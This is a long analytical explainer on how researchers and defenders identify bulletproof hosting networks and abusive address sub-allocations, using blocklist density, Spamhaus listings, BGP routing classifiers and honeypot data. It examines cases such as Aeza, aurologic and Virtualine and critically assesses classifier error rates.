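1. **Collect malicious addresses.** The system tracked botnet command servers, phishing pages and servers that supplied malware to visitors' browsers. For the last group, it ignored hacked websites that only redirected visitors and counted the separate server that the malware came from.
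2. **Check them again.** It tried each page or server regularly to see whether it was still active.
3. **Discard the short-lived ones.** A phishing page had to last at least three days and a command server four. Malware servers had no minimum, because few hosts took them down quickly.
4. **Add up the rest and adjust for size.** The total for each AS was multiplied by a factor that became smaller as the network's address space grew.

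On 1 June 2009, 417 ASes had at least one address that passed the filter. Stone-Gross and colleagues had no list of known rogue networks, so they compared their ten worst with other abuse lists and security blogs, and found support for all ten. This confirms that the ten networks hosted a lot of persistent abuse, but not that their owners welcomed it. LeaseWeb, ranked seventh, and OVH, ranked tenth, are large ordinary hosts that Alrwais and colleagues later named among the prominent companies with reseller programmes. Some of the abuse in FIRE's ranking may therefore have come from resellers, but a score for the whole AS couldn't identify them.

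BGP Ranking, which Alrwais and colleagues used to decide which networks were bulletproof, uses a simpler score. *BGP Ranking* (2013), by CIRCL, the Luxembourg security centre that runs the service, describes the score as the number of an AS's addresses on blocklists divided by the number of addresses the AS announces. Each blocklist has a weight, so a listing on one can count for more than a listing on another. In 2013 the service scored over 10,000 networks a day.

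Twelve listed addresses would be 0.29% of a network with 4,096 addresses, but only 0.0011% of one with about a million. With equal weights, the smaller network's score would be 256 times as high for the same abuse. According to its documentation, CIRCL's *BGP Ranking* software also stores scores for individual address blocks, but only for blocks that a network announces. ColoCrossing announces its reseller's eight addresses as part of a much larger block, so they would not get their own score.

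The persistence of individual addresses doesn't help much either. FIRE measured how long each address stayed malicious, so it would never have counted a tenant who moved a phishing page every two days, even if the page stayed inside one reseller's block for a year. An investigator would need to measure persistence across the block instead, for example by recording on how many days any of its addresses hosted abuse.

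Whole-network scores can miss even the rogue networks they were designed to detect. A study of the rival system ASwatch reported that BGP Ranking found about 34% of known malicious ASes over nearly three years, while ASwatch found 72%, according to CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper*.

Companies still give whole networks reputation scores. Silent Push, a security company, gives each network a "takedown reputation" from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those that are worse at removing malicious content, because a count of bad addresses ignores a network's size and responsiveness. The networks that scored above 90 were all small, with 4,096 addresses or fewer. Akamai's *Risky Business*, which describes the content delivery company's own risk scores for networks, reports that the largest 1,000 ASes hold about 84% of the IPv4 address space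 and the other 69,000 share the remaining 16%. A bulletproof reseller can therefore avoid small networks and still have most IPv4 addresses to rent from.

### How Spamhaus decides to list a block

Spamhaus relies on investigators more than on a score. Its main list, the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), averages 30,000 to 40,000 entries, including single addresses and ranges. Levine (2021), in *IP reputation lookup (prefix not single IP)*, explained to a network operators' mailing list that an entry normally begins with one address. Spamhaus may extend it to a /24 or more if it sees a pattern of abuse.

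Spamhaus bases its larger listings mostly on a company's conduct. It may list extended ranges, the company's own infrastructure or an entire network if the company ignores listings for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. It may also do so if the company provides bulletproof hosting or connects networks that Spamhaus has already told everyone to block. Such conduct is better evidence of intent than the density of malicious addresses, although an overworked abuse desk could ignore notices for months without colluding with anyone.

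Abuse notices usually go to the provider rather than the reseller. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explains that each SBL entry names the network that got the addresses directly from a registry. A complaint about the ColoCrossing reseller would go to ColoCrossing and count against it in Spamhaus' statistics, and only ColoCrossing could ask for the entry's removal. To close a spammer's account properly, the provider should also delete the customer's WHOIS registration. This keeps the record accurate but removes the evidence of who held the block when the abuse happened, so an investigator needs dated copies of WHOIS to match old listings with the right holder.

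Extended listings can also distort density. If Spamhaus sees five bad addresses and lists the surrounding /24, the number of listed addresses jumps from five to 256, even though nobody has observed any more abuse. A clean /27 inside that block would then have a measured density of 100%. The count should include only addresses where someone has observed abuse.

Spamhaus puts the worst blocks on a much smaller list called DROP, for "Don't Route Or Peer", and tells networks to refuse all traffic to and from them. The list covers ranges that criminals have hijacked and ranges that professional spammers, bulletproof hosts or other cybercriminals have leased. DROP used to contain only blocks that came directly from a registry. Sub-allocations went on a companion list, EDROP, so that cautious operators could use DROP alone. EDROP held just 101 blocks over nine months in 2016.

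Spamhaus (2024) merged EDROP into DROP on 10 April 2024, on the grounds that registries had run out of IPv4 addresses and most organisations now got theirs through brokers, usually for a limited time. Since the merger, listing depends on who uses a block, however they obtained it. The old EDROP file was still online on 18 November 2026, but it contained only a note about the merger (Spamhaus, 2026). Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* about DROP announces the merger but, confusingly, still includes the old rule, which excludes blocks that a legitimate network has reassigned to a customer.

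Spamhaus can now list a bulletproof reseller's sub-allocation on DROP, and it reviews the entries every day. But its listing policy is very conservative, so a reseller who mixes criminals with honest customers will probably stay off the list. A related list, ASN-DROP, covers whole autonomous systems, but only those that send no legitimate traffic, so ColoCrossing would never qualify.

Spamhaus also tracks groups of spammers and the addresses they use in its Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO). As of 2013, Spamhaus listed a group after more than three networks had disconnected it for spamming, and removed it after six months without spam, according to Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* (2013). Many internet providers checked the register before accepting a customer. In July 2016, Alrwais and colleagues found 110 entries, ten of them for people who ran bulletproof hosting. The entries included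 contact details, websites, and current and past address blocks. Spamhaus still maintains ROKSO records, and some now cover hijacked blocks.

ROKSO has an advantage over any measure of density for finding resellers, because a seller who abandons a dirty address block stays on the register. But it lists sellers only after they have been caught several times, and a provider that checked names against it would have found nothing on the persona that the researchers invented.

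### Size, shared servers and old software

The main objection to relying on density is that abuse also accumulates at honest companies because they are large, put many websites on each server or have customers who run old software. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their colleagues have tried to measure how much these factors matter.

Dividing by size solves only the most obvious part of the problem. *Rotten apples or bad harvest?* calls this step "naive normalization" because it ignores other differences between providers and because the estimates of size are themselves unreliable. Addresses are a particularly bad measure of size in shared hosting, where many customers' websites share a server and often an address. Suppose two hosts each have 1,000 addresses, of which 20 are listed for phishing, so both have a density of 2%. One has 200,000 websites and the other has 2,000.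 If the usual rate is one phishing page per 10,000 websites, the first should have 20 and the second should have 0.2. The first host is ordinary, and the second has a hundred times as much phishing as expected.

More recent evidence also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. The Internet Society reports that cloud companies with a large market share don't necessarily have a large share of malicious domains. It takes this to suggest that providers' policies and abuse handling matter, though their effect is hard to measure.

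Old software is harder to correct for, because the host and the customer share responsibility for it. A provider's rate of hacked websites depends partly on its customers' own security, which the provider can't directly control (Tajalizadehkhoob et al., 2018, *Disentangling Joint Responsibility for Web Security in Shared Hosting*). *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob et al., 2017) collected 15 security indicators from 442,684 domains at 1,259 shared hosting providers and reduced the indicators to four underlying factors. Providers significantly influenced two of these, the security of the web server and the security of the web applications running on it. The other two were the security of a site's content and the precautions its webmaster took.

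Together, the four factors explained between 10% and 19% of the variation in phishing and malware among providers of similar size. Poor patching is therefore a cause of clusters, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained. The rest can't be attributed to intent, because it includes everything the study didn't measure, such as prices, the vetting of new customers and luck. The study also covered only shared hosting, where the provider controls much of the software. Someone who rents a whole server from a reseller usually installs all the software, so the reseller has less influence over patching and less responsibility for it.

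*Rotten apples or bad harvest?* proposes a statistical model that corrects for providers' structural properties as well as their size. The model estimates how much abuse a provider of a given kind would be expected to have, and an investigator can compare this with the amount found. Someone has to decide which properties to include. Low prices attract criminals, for instance, so adjusting for price is fair to a cheap but honest host. But it also makes a host look less suspicious if it keeps prices low and sign-up checks short to attract criminals.

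Models of this kind need many observations, and a reseller with 32 addresses doesn't provide them. It is more practical to compare the reseller's block with other blocks of the same size at the same provider, much as the threshold calculation uses the provider's own listing rate. The customers who hold these blocks pay similar prices and deal with the same abuse desk. If one /27 has twelve listed addresses and its neighbours have none or one, the provider's policies can't explain the difference, but the reseller's customers can. Those customers may be criminals who rented servers or small businesses that never updated their software. FIRE's treatment of malware suggests a way to tell them apart, because a server that supplies malware to visitors from many hacked websites is more likely to belong to criminals than the hacked websites are.

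## Can a rogue network be recognised by its routing and traffic?

A network's routes are public from the moment it announces them, so researchers have tried to recognise rogue networks by their routing before anyone notices abuse and adds it to a blocklist. Investigators also look at which carriers connect a network and how much unwanted traffic it sends. These methods work only if the bulletproof host has its own AS number or rents from a network made up mostly of bulletproof hosts.

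### Changing carriers and short-lived routes

Every BGP announcement includes the sequence of networks it has passed through. Public archives store the announcements, so anyone can look up which upstream provider connected a network on a given day and how long the network announced each of its address blocks.

Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015) used this history in *ASwatch* to look for networks "fully dedicated to supporting cybercrime". They reasoned that such a network keeps moving to evade detection and disconnection. It announces routes for short periods and often changes the networks it connects through, which they call "aggressive re-wiring". Their system judges a network only by this kind of behaviour and uses no abuse data.

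One objection to scores such as BGP Ranking, which count an AS's blocklisted addresses, is that they can flag a network only once attacks are under way. Another is that they can't separate a malicious network from an honest one that criminals exploit. Routing might separate the two, because an honest network with many hacked customers has no particular reason to keep changing carriers.

ASwatch detected up to 93% of known malicious networks with a false positive rate of 5%. In the longer comparison that CIRCL quotes, ASwatch found 72% and BGP Ranking found 34%. The 72% figure is probably closer to what a user would get, since "up to 93%" describes the best result.

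### What a 5% false positive rate means for the whole internet

By Akamai's count there are about 70,000 autonomous systems, so a 5% false positive rate means roughly 3,500 false alarms. Nobody knows how many of the 70,000 are rogue, but the false discovery rate is high for any plausible number:

| Rogue networks among 70,000 | Rogue networks flagged (93%) | Honest networks flagged (5%) | False discovery rate |
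|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 3,495 | 97% |
| 500 | 465 | 3,475 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 3,450 | 79% |
| 3,500 | 3,255 | 3,325 | 51% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, one network in twenty would have to be rogue for half of ASwatch's alarms to be correct. Konte and colleagues consider that rate reasonable for a system that complements other defences. This seems fair for a spam filter, which can treat an alarm as one reason among many to distrust a message. They also suggest that a reputation system could help law enforcement choose networks to take down, but there an ASwatch alarm is only a reason to start investigating.

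### Learning from 23 hijackers

A network hijacks a block when it announces addresses that belong to somebody else. Other networks may then send it the owner's traffic, because BGP has no built-in check of who holds what. In 2019, Testart, Richter and colleagues, in *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, looked for networks that do this repeatedly, sometimes for years. They had very few known examples to learn from, which is also the main difficulty in recognising bulletproof hosts. They built their classifier as follows:

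1. **Label some networks.** They read five years of messages on a network operators' mailing list and found 23 ASes that operators had repeatedly accused of hijacking. For comparison they used 217 legitimate ASes, mostly members of MANRS, an initiative whose members promise to follow good routing practice.
2. **Build a history.** They reconstructed the global routing table for every five minutes from 2014 to 2018 and worked out when each AS had announced each block.
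3. **Measure the behaviour.** The measurements included how long announcements lasted, how much the number of blocks fluctuated, how many registries the blocks came from, and how often two networks announced the same block at once.
4. **Train the classifier.** It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts networks by a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, and the trees vote. A classifier that called every network legitimate would be right for 90% of the labelled ones, so the researchers resampled the examples to make the two groups more equal.

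Some differences were visible without a classifier. British Telecom announced about 200 blocks over the five years, most of them for long periods. AS 3266, which belonged to Bitcanal, announced almost 1,200 in less than three years, usually for a short time.

The classifier flagged about 900 networks. Testart and colleagues found evidence of malicious activity for some of them, but others had made configuration errors or had legitimate reasons to announce other people's addresses.

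Five years later, Jaw, Müller and colleagues repeated the study in *Serial BGP Hijackers*, using one snapshot of the routing table per day. They trained a new version of the classifier on the same labelled networks. It had 75% recall and a 3% false discovery rate, while the original version, retrained on the smaller dataset, had 99% recall and a 12% false discovery rate.

They then applied the new classifier to 10,622 networks active between 2019 and 2023, and it flagged 766. Only 279 of these were among those flagged in 2019, though the two studies covered different years. The researchers checked the 766 against other evidence:

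| What they found | Networks |
|---|---|
| AS numbers that suggest a configuration error | 19 |
| Services that protect customers from denial-of-service attacks | 14 |
| On a published list of abusive networks | 45 |
| Not on those lists, but had announced a block while it was on a Spamhaus DROP list | 84 |
| None of the above | 604 |

Independent evidence of abuse exists for 129 of the 766 networks, or about one in six. The rest aren't necessarily innocent, but a 3% false discovery rate would suggest a much higher share. The choice of legitimate examples may explain part of the difference. Members of a routing security initiative presumably have tidier routing than the average network, so the classifier had little chance to learn what a legitimate network with messy routing looks like. DDoS protection services, for example, announce a customer's address block to filter attack traffic, which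 looks like a hijack in BGP.

More encouragingly, the 84 networks had together announced 90% of the 1,360 blocks on the DROP lists. The worst address space seems to pass through networks with erratic routing.

Despite public accusations, nine of the 23 original hijackers were still active at the end of 2022, and the median number of blocks they announced each day had risen from 30 to 131.

### Hijacking is different from tolerant hosting

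A hijacker takes addresses without the holder's permission, whereas a bulletproof host usually owns or rents its addresses. If the host keeps the same address blocks and carrier for years, its routing will look as stable as British Telecom's, even if it serves many criminals. Two networks won't announce its blocks at the same time, since nobody else claims them.

A host that leases addresses looks more like a hijacker, because its blocks change often and may come from different registries. But honest companies lease addresses too, so a classifier that treats these signs as suspicious will flag some of those companies.

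An apparent hijack can be an arrangement between companies. Jaw and colleagues examined AS 19529, which the 2019 study had presented as a newly discovered hijacker. Three other networks were announcing 42% of its blocks at the same time, but all three had a customer-provider relationship with it. The researchers declined to call AS 134190 malicious, even though it announced blocks belonging to about 15 networks in several regions and had no known relationship with any of them.

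Both hijacking studies also left out networks that had announced fewer than ten address blocks in five years. Only about 11% of the networks in the newer data met that threshold, so a small bulletproof host could easily go unexamined.

### Small networks that share a carrier

A bulletproof host doesn't need to keep changing carriers if it finds one that won't disconnect it. ASwatch would then have less to detect, but the host's choice of carrier becomes informative, especially if other suspicious networks use the same one. *Sweeping the IP space* took this approach in 2014, mapping the connections between autonomous systems to look for places where malicious ones gathered.

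The best-documented recent case is aurologic, a German company that sells servers, data centre space and connectivity to other networks. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) ranked networks by how much confirmed malicious infrastructure they had for their size. It found more than a dozen suspicious hosting networks that connected through aurologic. Five examples show how heavily they depended on it in the second half of 2025:

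| Network | Blocks announced | Share routed through aurologic |
|---|---|---|
| Femo IT Solutions | 2 | All |
| Global-Data System IT Corporation | 11 | All |
| AS 209800, registered as metaspinner net | 12 | All |
| Railnet | 19 | About 95% |
| Aeza International | – | About 50% |

Recorded Future believes that the bulletproof host Defhost controls Femo. Femo had only two address blocks, so it would have been too small for the hijacker classifiers unless it had announced others earlier.

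A dozen rogue customers are more suspicious at a carrier with few customers than at one with many. Suppose that 1% of small networks are rogue and that they choose carriers at random. A carrier with 1,000 small networks as customers would have about a 30% chance of having twelve or more rogue ones. For a carrier with 200, the chance would be about one in a million.

Rogue networks choose carriers that they expect will keep them connected, so a cluster of them too large to be chance suggests that the carrier is slow to disconnect customers. The reason could be profit, principle or an understaffed abuse desk. Recorded Future says it can't confirm why so many of these networks use aurologic, and that negligence is hard to tell from complicity.

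Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, had already defended the company in public. In April 2025, Spamhaus wrote that aurologic had a considerable history of helping bulletproof hosting spread. Hofmann denied this, said that his staff "react according to applicable law" to abuse reports, and described neutrality as "the art of being impartial". He had told journalists in 2024 that he waits for the authorities to contact him, because he would eventually have no sales if he threw everyone out. When the US sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, he said that Aeza Group LLC wasn't his customer. This was correct, but aurologic was still a main carrier for Aeza International, a British company on the same sanctions list.

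Hofmann's argument has some force. A carrier moves traffic for whole networks and can't see which of a customer's tenants are criminals, and German law may not have required it to drop a company that only the US and Britain had sanctioned. But a carrier can read the same public reports as everyone else, and DataCamp, Aeza's previous carrier, had ended its contract with Aeza in 2024.

### Aeza after the sanctions

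Registration and routing records together can show whether a sanctioned network has really gone. Recorded Future used RIPE's records to reconstruct the week after the US sanctions of 1 July 2025:

- **1–2 July:** A Serbian organisation called Smart Digital Ideas appeared in the RIPE database within hours of the announcement, and Aeza began moving its American addresses there.
- **3–4 July:** A British company, Hypercore, emerged and received the block 45.142.122.0/24, which Smart Digital Ideas had held for only a day.
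- **7 July:** Smart Digital Ideas got its own AS number. The sponsor, the organisation that requests such a number on a customer's behalf, was Aeza International.

A defender who blocked only the names on the sanctions list would have missed the two new companies, but could have spotted them as they appeared by tracking the IP addresses.

Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* followed the addresses for longer. Qurium is a Swedish foundation that investigates online disinformation, and its findings are reported in a Russian news article, *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026). Aeza's main network had about 6,400 IPv4 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and a related network, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000, in 536 ranges averaging about one /24 each. Eleven legal entities held more than two thirds of the addresses, and carriers had kept connecting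 infrastructure that now formally belonged to other companies.

These figures describe only the network's size and corporate structure. Antipov notes that the investigation doesn't prove that all 137,000 addresses serve criminals, or that attacks increased after the sanctions. Some of the growth came before July 2025.

*From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports that Aeza denies protecting criminals and says it complies with all legal requirements. One of its founders, whom Russian police arrested in April 2025, said that the drug market BlackSprut had been the customer of an Aeza reseller, and that Aeza dropped the reseller after many reports from Spamhaus. Resellers had also advertised Aeza's servers as "bulletproof". If the founder's account is true, Aeza was like an ordinary provider with a bad reseller. BGP data can't confirm or refute the account, because the reseller's tenants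 and Aeza's own would have used the same routes.

### One service under many names

Virtualine, the host whose website the FBI seized in October 2026, also went by the names Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech, according to the US Department of Justice. Some of these are forum aliases, while Lanedo and Omegatech also appear in network records. One range of addresses, 178.16.52.0/22, links those two names to an earlier one:

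| Date | Name attached to the addresses | Network that announced them | Main carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | metaspinner net | AS 209800 | aurologic |
| From 16 October 2025 | Lanedo Datacenter | AS 214943 (Railnet) | aurologic |
| During 2026 | Omegatech | AS 202412 | Pfcloud |

The 2025 entries come from Recorded Future. All twelve blocks of AS 209800 moved to Lanedo on the same day, when the network had at least 76 confirmed command servers and was attracting attention. The 2026 entry comes from *Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting* (Johnson, 2026). The busiest malicious address it reports at Omegatech, 178.16.52.101, is in the same range.

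Two of the three names probably belonged to innocent companies. Metaspinner net is a real software firm in Hamburg, and it gave Recorded Future evidence that somebody had registered the network with a forged agreement. A check against public company records could have exposed the fraud. Lanedo was also the name of a German software consultancy. An investigator who trusted the registry entry would have blamed the company whose identity was stolen. The route history still identified the network, because it kept using the same addresses when its name changed.

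Other records supported the link between the fake metaspinner network and Virtualine. Its website shared a server with Virtualine's domains. The network's addresses came from a Turkish provider that had also sponsored several other suspicious networks, all created in 2025. A shared address supplier or carrier is weak evidence by itself but useful in combination with the other evidence.

Recorded Future (2026) attributes Virtualine's survival to rapid rebranding and abuse of the registries' resources. The seizure affected a website rather than the address blocks. On the day they announced it, prosecutors said Virtualine was still hosting a customer's criminal site. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities had neither named nor charged Virtualine's operators.

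### Five months of watching Omegatech

Johnson works for Black Hills Information Security, a company that monitors its clients' computers for attacks. Over five months in 2026, the company recorded about 150 alerts that involved Omegatech. Most of the attacks began with a web page that showed a fake test to check whether the visitor was human. The page told the visitor to open the Windows "Run" box and paste in a command that it had already copied to the clipboard. The company confirmed four cases in which the command ran.

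The attacks all began with a page hosted at Omegatech, on at least seven addresses in six /24s, but then followed four different patterns. One fetched its next program from Amazon's cloud storage, and another read the address of its command server from a blockchain. The attackers also kept changing domain names, and twelve of them pointed to the busiest address.

Johnson therefore recommends blocking the entire AS. He found nothing legitimate in the monitored environments that depended on it, so blocking it poses little risk to those clients, but other companies might have customers or suppliers there. The finding that every attack began at Omegatech is also weaker than it sounds, because the study covered only attacks from that network.

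The density measure would have missed this network if based only on these sightings. Omegatech announced 24 blocks of size /24, or 6,144 addresses, so seven bad addresses give a density of only 0.11%, which an ordinary provider can easily have. Omegatech was suspicious because various kinds of attacks started there, it was very new (it received its addresses in January 2026) and it appeared to have no honest use.

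### Counting scans with decoy machines

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is probably a scan, an attack or a mistake. Operators can count these connections by source network. HoneyLabs' *Autonomous Systems Emissions Index (AEI index)* divides the number of probes a network sends over 90 days by the addresses it announces, so a small busy network can outrank a large quiet one. In one version of the ranking, the leading network had sent 405,800 probes, and its score implies that it announced only 768 addresses.

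A high score doesn't prove malice. HoneyLabs notes that several networks near the top scan the internet for research or security, and it lets readers hide those it recognises. A low score is even weaker evidence that a network is clean, because a server hosting a phishing page responds to visitors and never contacts a honeypot, so a host that rented only to phishers could score zero.

The counts also change abruptly. An AI agent called kevlar-agent compiles weekly figures for 25 networks on a list of bulletproof hosts. They are useful only as an illustration, but the swings in them are large. The figures below come from kevlar-agent (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting Watch*, and from a later report by kevlar-agent:

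| Network | Honeypot events, 19–26 October 2026 | Honeypot events, 2–9 November 2026 | Events from its busiest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeza International | 8,835 | 0 | 8,816 (October) |
| Proton66 | 1,348 | 16,958 | 14,938 (November) |
| Pfcloud | 21,933 | 16,761 | 6,231 (November) |
| All 25 networks | 32,387 | 35,291 | – |

Aeza's count was zero in November because one machine had stopped scanning, which is little evidence that the company had reformed in a fortnight. Two weeks later, Pfcloud alone accounted for 97.7% of the events in kevlar-agent's figures. In September, according to kevlar-agent, five Pfcloud machines scanning a single server made almost half of the connections recorded by a separate set of sensors. They had divided the server's ports among themselves, about 13,000 each, so that no machine covered a suspicious number.

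A network's weekly total of probes reflects one or two tenants more than the company that rents to them. It also depends on sensor coverage, which varies from week to week. Counting the different machines that sent probes, or the days on which they did so, would give a steadier measure. The 90-day window that HoneyLabs uses also helps, though one very active machine can still dominate the total.

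### A reseller without a network

Routing evidence becomes less useful when a host rents from another network, as Virtualine did. In 2025 it leased at least fourteen blocks that Railnet announced. Railnet also announced blocks for two other bulletproof brands, DripHosting and RetryHost, so all three appeared in BGP as one network. Recorded Future could tell them apart because the RIPE database listed them as holders of particular blocks and because they advertised on forums. Railnet was itself suspicious, so a defender could at least block the whole network without much harm.

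The reseller at ColoCrossing has no route of its own, so it leaves no trace in routing data. ColoCrossing's announcement stays the same whatever the reseller's tenants do. If the reseller moves to another provider, BGP still shows no change, because the new provider was already announcing its own block. Even a separate route for the /29 would probably be filtered out of the data. Testart and colleagues discarded any route that appeared in five or fewer of their several hundred data sources, and two thirds of the discarded IPv4 routes were for blocks smaller than a /24.

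ASwatch could only score ColoCrossing as a whole, and ColoCrossing's choice of carriers is not evidence about one customer with a $79 server. Honeypots are slightly more useful because they record the exact address that sent each probe. If the provider has registered the reseller's block of eight addresses, an investigator can count the probes from that block separately, but this will only expose tenants who scan.

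## How does a classifier pick out bad sub-allocations, and how often is it right?

A reseller with no routes of its own still depends on DNS, because victims and infected machines usually find a criminal's server by name. Passive DNS archives record those names, and WHOIS shows which addresses belong together. In 2017, Alrwais and colleagues combined the two sources to build a classifier that evaluates each sub-allocation separately. In its main test, it caught 98% of the bad blocks and flagged very few clean ones. But it caught only a third of the blocks in which bulletproof sellers had rented servers to the researchers. When it scanned the whole internet, probably at least one in seven of its flags was wrong.

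### Which blocks the classifier examines

The five registries held about 8.3 million sub-allocations on a typical day. The researchers kept only those that passed three filters:

- **The block has no smaller registered block inside it.** Otherwise one customer's domains would also count against the larger block around it.
- **More than ten hostnames point to it.** A hostname here is a name such as mail.example.com, so several can belong to one registered domain.
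- **More than 25% of its addresses appear in passive DNS.**

The second and third thresholds came from the average values for 500 well-known hosting companies, since the aim was to keep blocks used for hosting. About 192,000 blocks a day passed, or 2.3% of the total.

One block that passed was a spammer's /28 inside ColoCrossing's network. Thirteen hostnames pointed to it, all under viralmoneyraising.net. Four were active from at least January 2015 until August 2016, while eight lasted less than two weeks. The classifier flagged the block, but its WHOIS record had disappeared by the time the researchers examined it.

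Some resellers' blocks never reach the classifier because they fail an earlier filter. To get through, the researchers' own /29 from ColoCrossing would have needed at least three addresses in use and eleven hostnames. If its only tenant had run a botnet's command server under a single name, the block would have failed the second filter. The system's recall figures cover only blocks that passed all three filters.

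### The fourteen measurements

For each remaining block, the system calculates 14 numbers, or features. Eleven come from passive DNS, two from WHOIS and one from BGP Ranking's score for the provider's network.

| What the system measures | Features | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 1 | None given |
| Age of the WHOIS record | 1 | Criminals tend to move to another block after a few months |
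| Reputation of the provider's AS | 1 | Abuse in customers' blocks slightly worsens the provider's score |
| DNS look-ups per day | 1 | Earlier systems used it to detect malicious domains |
| Days with any DNS activity, relative to the block's age | 1 | A bulletproof host puts a block to work for as long as it pays for it |
| Hostnames per day, and their age | 2 | Earlier systems used similar features for domains |
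| Turnover of hostnames | 1 | Criminals' sites come and go faster than honest ones |
| Addresses active per day, and their age | 2 | Earlier systems used similar features for domains |
| Turnover of addresses, and how long each stays in continuous use | 2 | Bulletproof hosts rotate addresses to avoid blocklists |
| Share of the block's addresses in use | 2 | A bulletproof host wants income from every address |

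The classifier does not use the density of blocklisted addresses in a block, so it can flag a block whose addresses have never appeared on a blocklist. The average sub-allocation in Europe had only 130 addresses, and most blocklists cover too few addresses to give a useful count for a block that small.

The researchers preferred features that a reseller would find hard to evade without hurting its business. For example, a reseller could leave half its addresses empty to look less busy, but it would lose the rent on them. It could also stop rotating addresses, but this would make its tenants easier to blocklist.

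Some of the reasons are better supported than others. Among the bulletproof hosts in Spamhaus' register of spam operations (ROKSO), 60% used every address in their blocks, which fits the idea that they want income from all of them. Bad blocks in the labelled data were younger than clean ones, averaging about 1,000 days compared with 3,000, but nearly three years is a long time for a criminal who supposedly moves on after a few months. A block that an honest company registered last month will also look young.

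### Collecting bad and clean examples

The classifier needed examples of both kinds of block. For the bad ones, the researchers took 15 from Spamhaus' Edrop list and 876 from current ROKSO entries. Few of the people in ROKSO ran bulletproof hosting, so the classifier may have learned more about spammers' blocks than resellers'.

For the clean examples, they looked up the blocks of leading hosting companies. A block counted as clean if Spamhaus' database of internet providers had nothing against the company, and as "noisy" if it had an entry. They used these to build two training sets:

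| Training set | Bad blocks | Clean blocks | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 891 | 179, none of them noisy | 83% |
| B | 891 | 818, of which 751 are noisy | 52% |

Spamhaus' records determined which blocks were bad and which hosts were above suspicion. A high score on this data mostly means that the classifier's results match Spamhaus' records. The researchers warn that such lists may over-represent extreme cases, which are the easiest to investigate.

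### Buying from bulletproof sellers

The researchers became customers to get examples that didn't depend on a blocklist. They found sellers on underground forums and through contact details in ROKSO, and approached them by website, e-mail or chat. They always asked for a free test address first, and usually didn't buy if they got one. They spent $1,155 with twelve services and got test addresses from two more, which gave them 37 addresses in 21 sub-allocations.

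The cheapest purchase was $12 for shared hosting where the seller would ignore copyright complaints. The most expensive was $350 for a virtual server that could run a botnet, with "fast flux", a service that keeps changing the addresses behind a domain name. Another seller quoted $650 for a dedicated server with protection against Spamhaus. A Russian seller accepted a Bitcoin payment but returned it within minutes, having decided that customers who couldn't speak Russian were probably security researchers.

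In three of the purchases, the seller moved the researchers to a different sub-allocation after their address appeared on a blocklist. This weakens the case for blocking entire sub-allocations, because these sellers had others to move their tenants to.

The researchers used the 21 blocks only for testing, because they often had only one address from a block and couldn't label the rest of the block bad.

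### 98% recall on familiar data

The researchers tried a random forest and a support vector machine, and preferred the random forest. Like the classifier for hijackers, it takes a vote among decision trees, here 100, each trained on a random selection of the examples. The support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates bad examples from clean ones, had lower recall on both training sets.

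Each model was tested by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled blocks into five parts. The model trains on four parts and is tested on the fifth, and this repeats until every part has been used for testing.

| Random forest trained on | Recall | False discovery rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 96% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Set B | 98% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

At these rates, the model caught about 873 of the 891 bad blocks in Set B and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 818 clean ones. The two error rates are almost equal because the set contains similar numbers of bad and clean blocks.

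Cross-validation is a fairly easy test here because a spammer in ROKSO can hold dozens of similar blocks, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The researchers don't mention keeping each spammer's blocks together. If they didn't, part of the 98% may come from the classifier recognising spammers it was trained on.

### Results on unfamiliar blocks

The researchers tested both models on the labelled blocks they had not used for training. Most of these labels are less reliable, but the results are a better guide to how the classifier handles new blocks.

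| Blocks | Number | Flagged by the Set B model | Flagged by the Set A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing addresses from bulletproof sellers | 21 | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| From archived ROKSO entries | 862 | 55% | 53% |
| Clean, from the top 500 hosts | 112 | 42.9% | Used in training |
| Noisy, from the top 500 hosts | 43 | 2.4% | 23.9% |
| Hosting very popular websites | 2,238 | 4.5% | 16% |

The Set B model missed 14 of the 21 blocks that contained the researchers' purchases. Some of these misses are defensible, because "clean" is the right label for a large, mostly legitimate block where a bulletproof seller rents one server, though that label doesn't help anyone looking for the seller. With only 21 blocks, the result is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 15% to 57%, but even 57% is far below 98%.

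The archived ROKSO entries give a similar result with a larger sample. They cover blocks that a spammer has since given up. To reduce the chance of classifying a block's next holder instead, the researchers used only entries whose WHOIS record had been created or changed no more than ten days before Spamhaus archived them. Some mismatches probably remained, so 55% may slightly understate the classifier's performance.

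The model wrongly flagged 48 of the 112 clean blocks from the top 500 hosts, a false positive rate of 43%. All 48 dated from 1997 and belonged to a single cloud provider, LanLogic. Without LanLogic's blocks, the rate would have been zero. The researchers suggest that blocks which have served so many customers for so long were bound to host something abusive at some point, but that wouldn't make them bulletproof. Errors are likely to come in batches like this, with most of one honest provider's customers flagged at once.

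### How many of the 20,000 flags were wrong?

On 12 July 2016, the Set B model flagged about 20,000 of the roughly 192,000 blocks that had passed the filters. The 1.5% false discovery rate, which would imply 300 mistakes, does not apply to these flags because it comes from a collection in which 52% of the blocks were bad. Bad blocks were much rarer in the scan.

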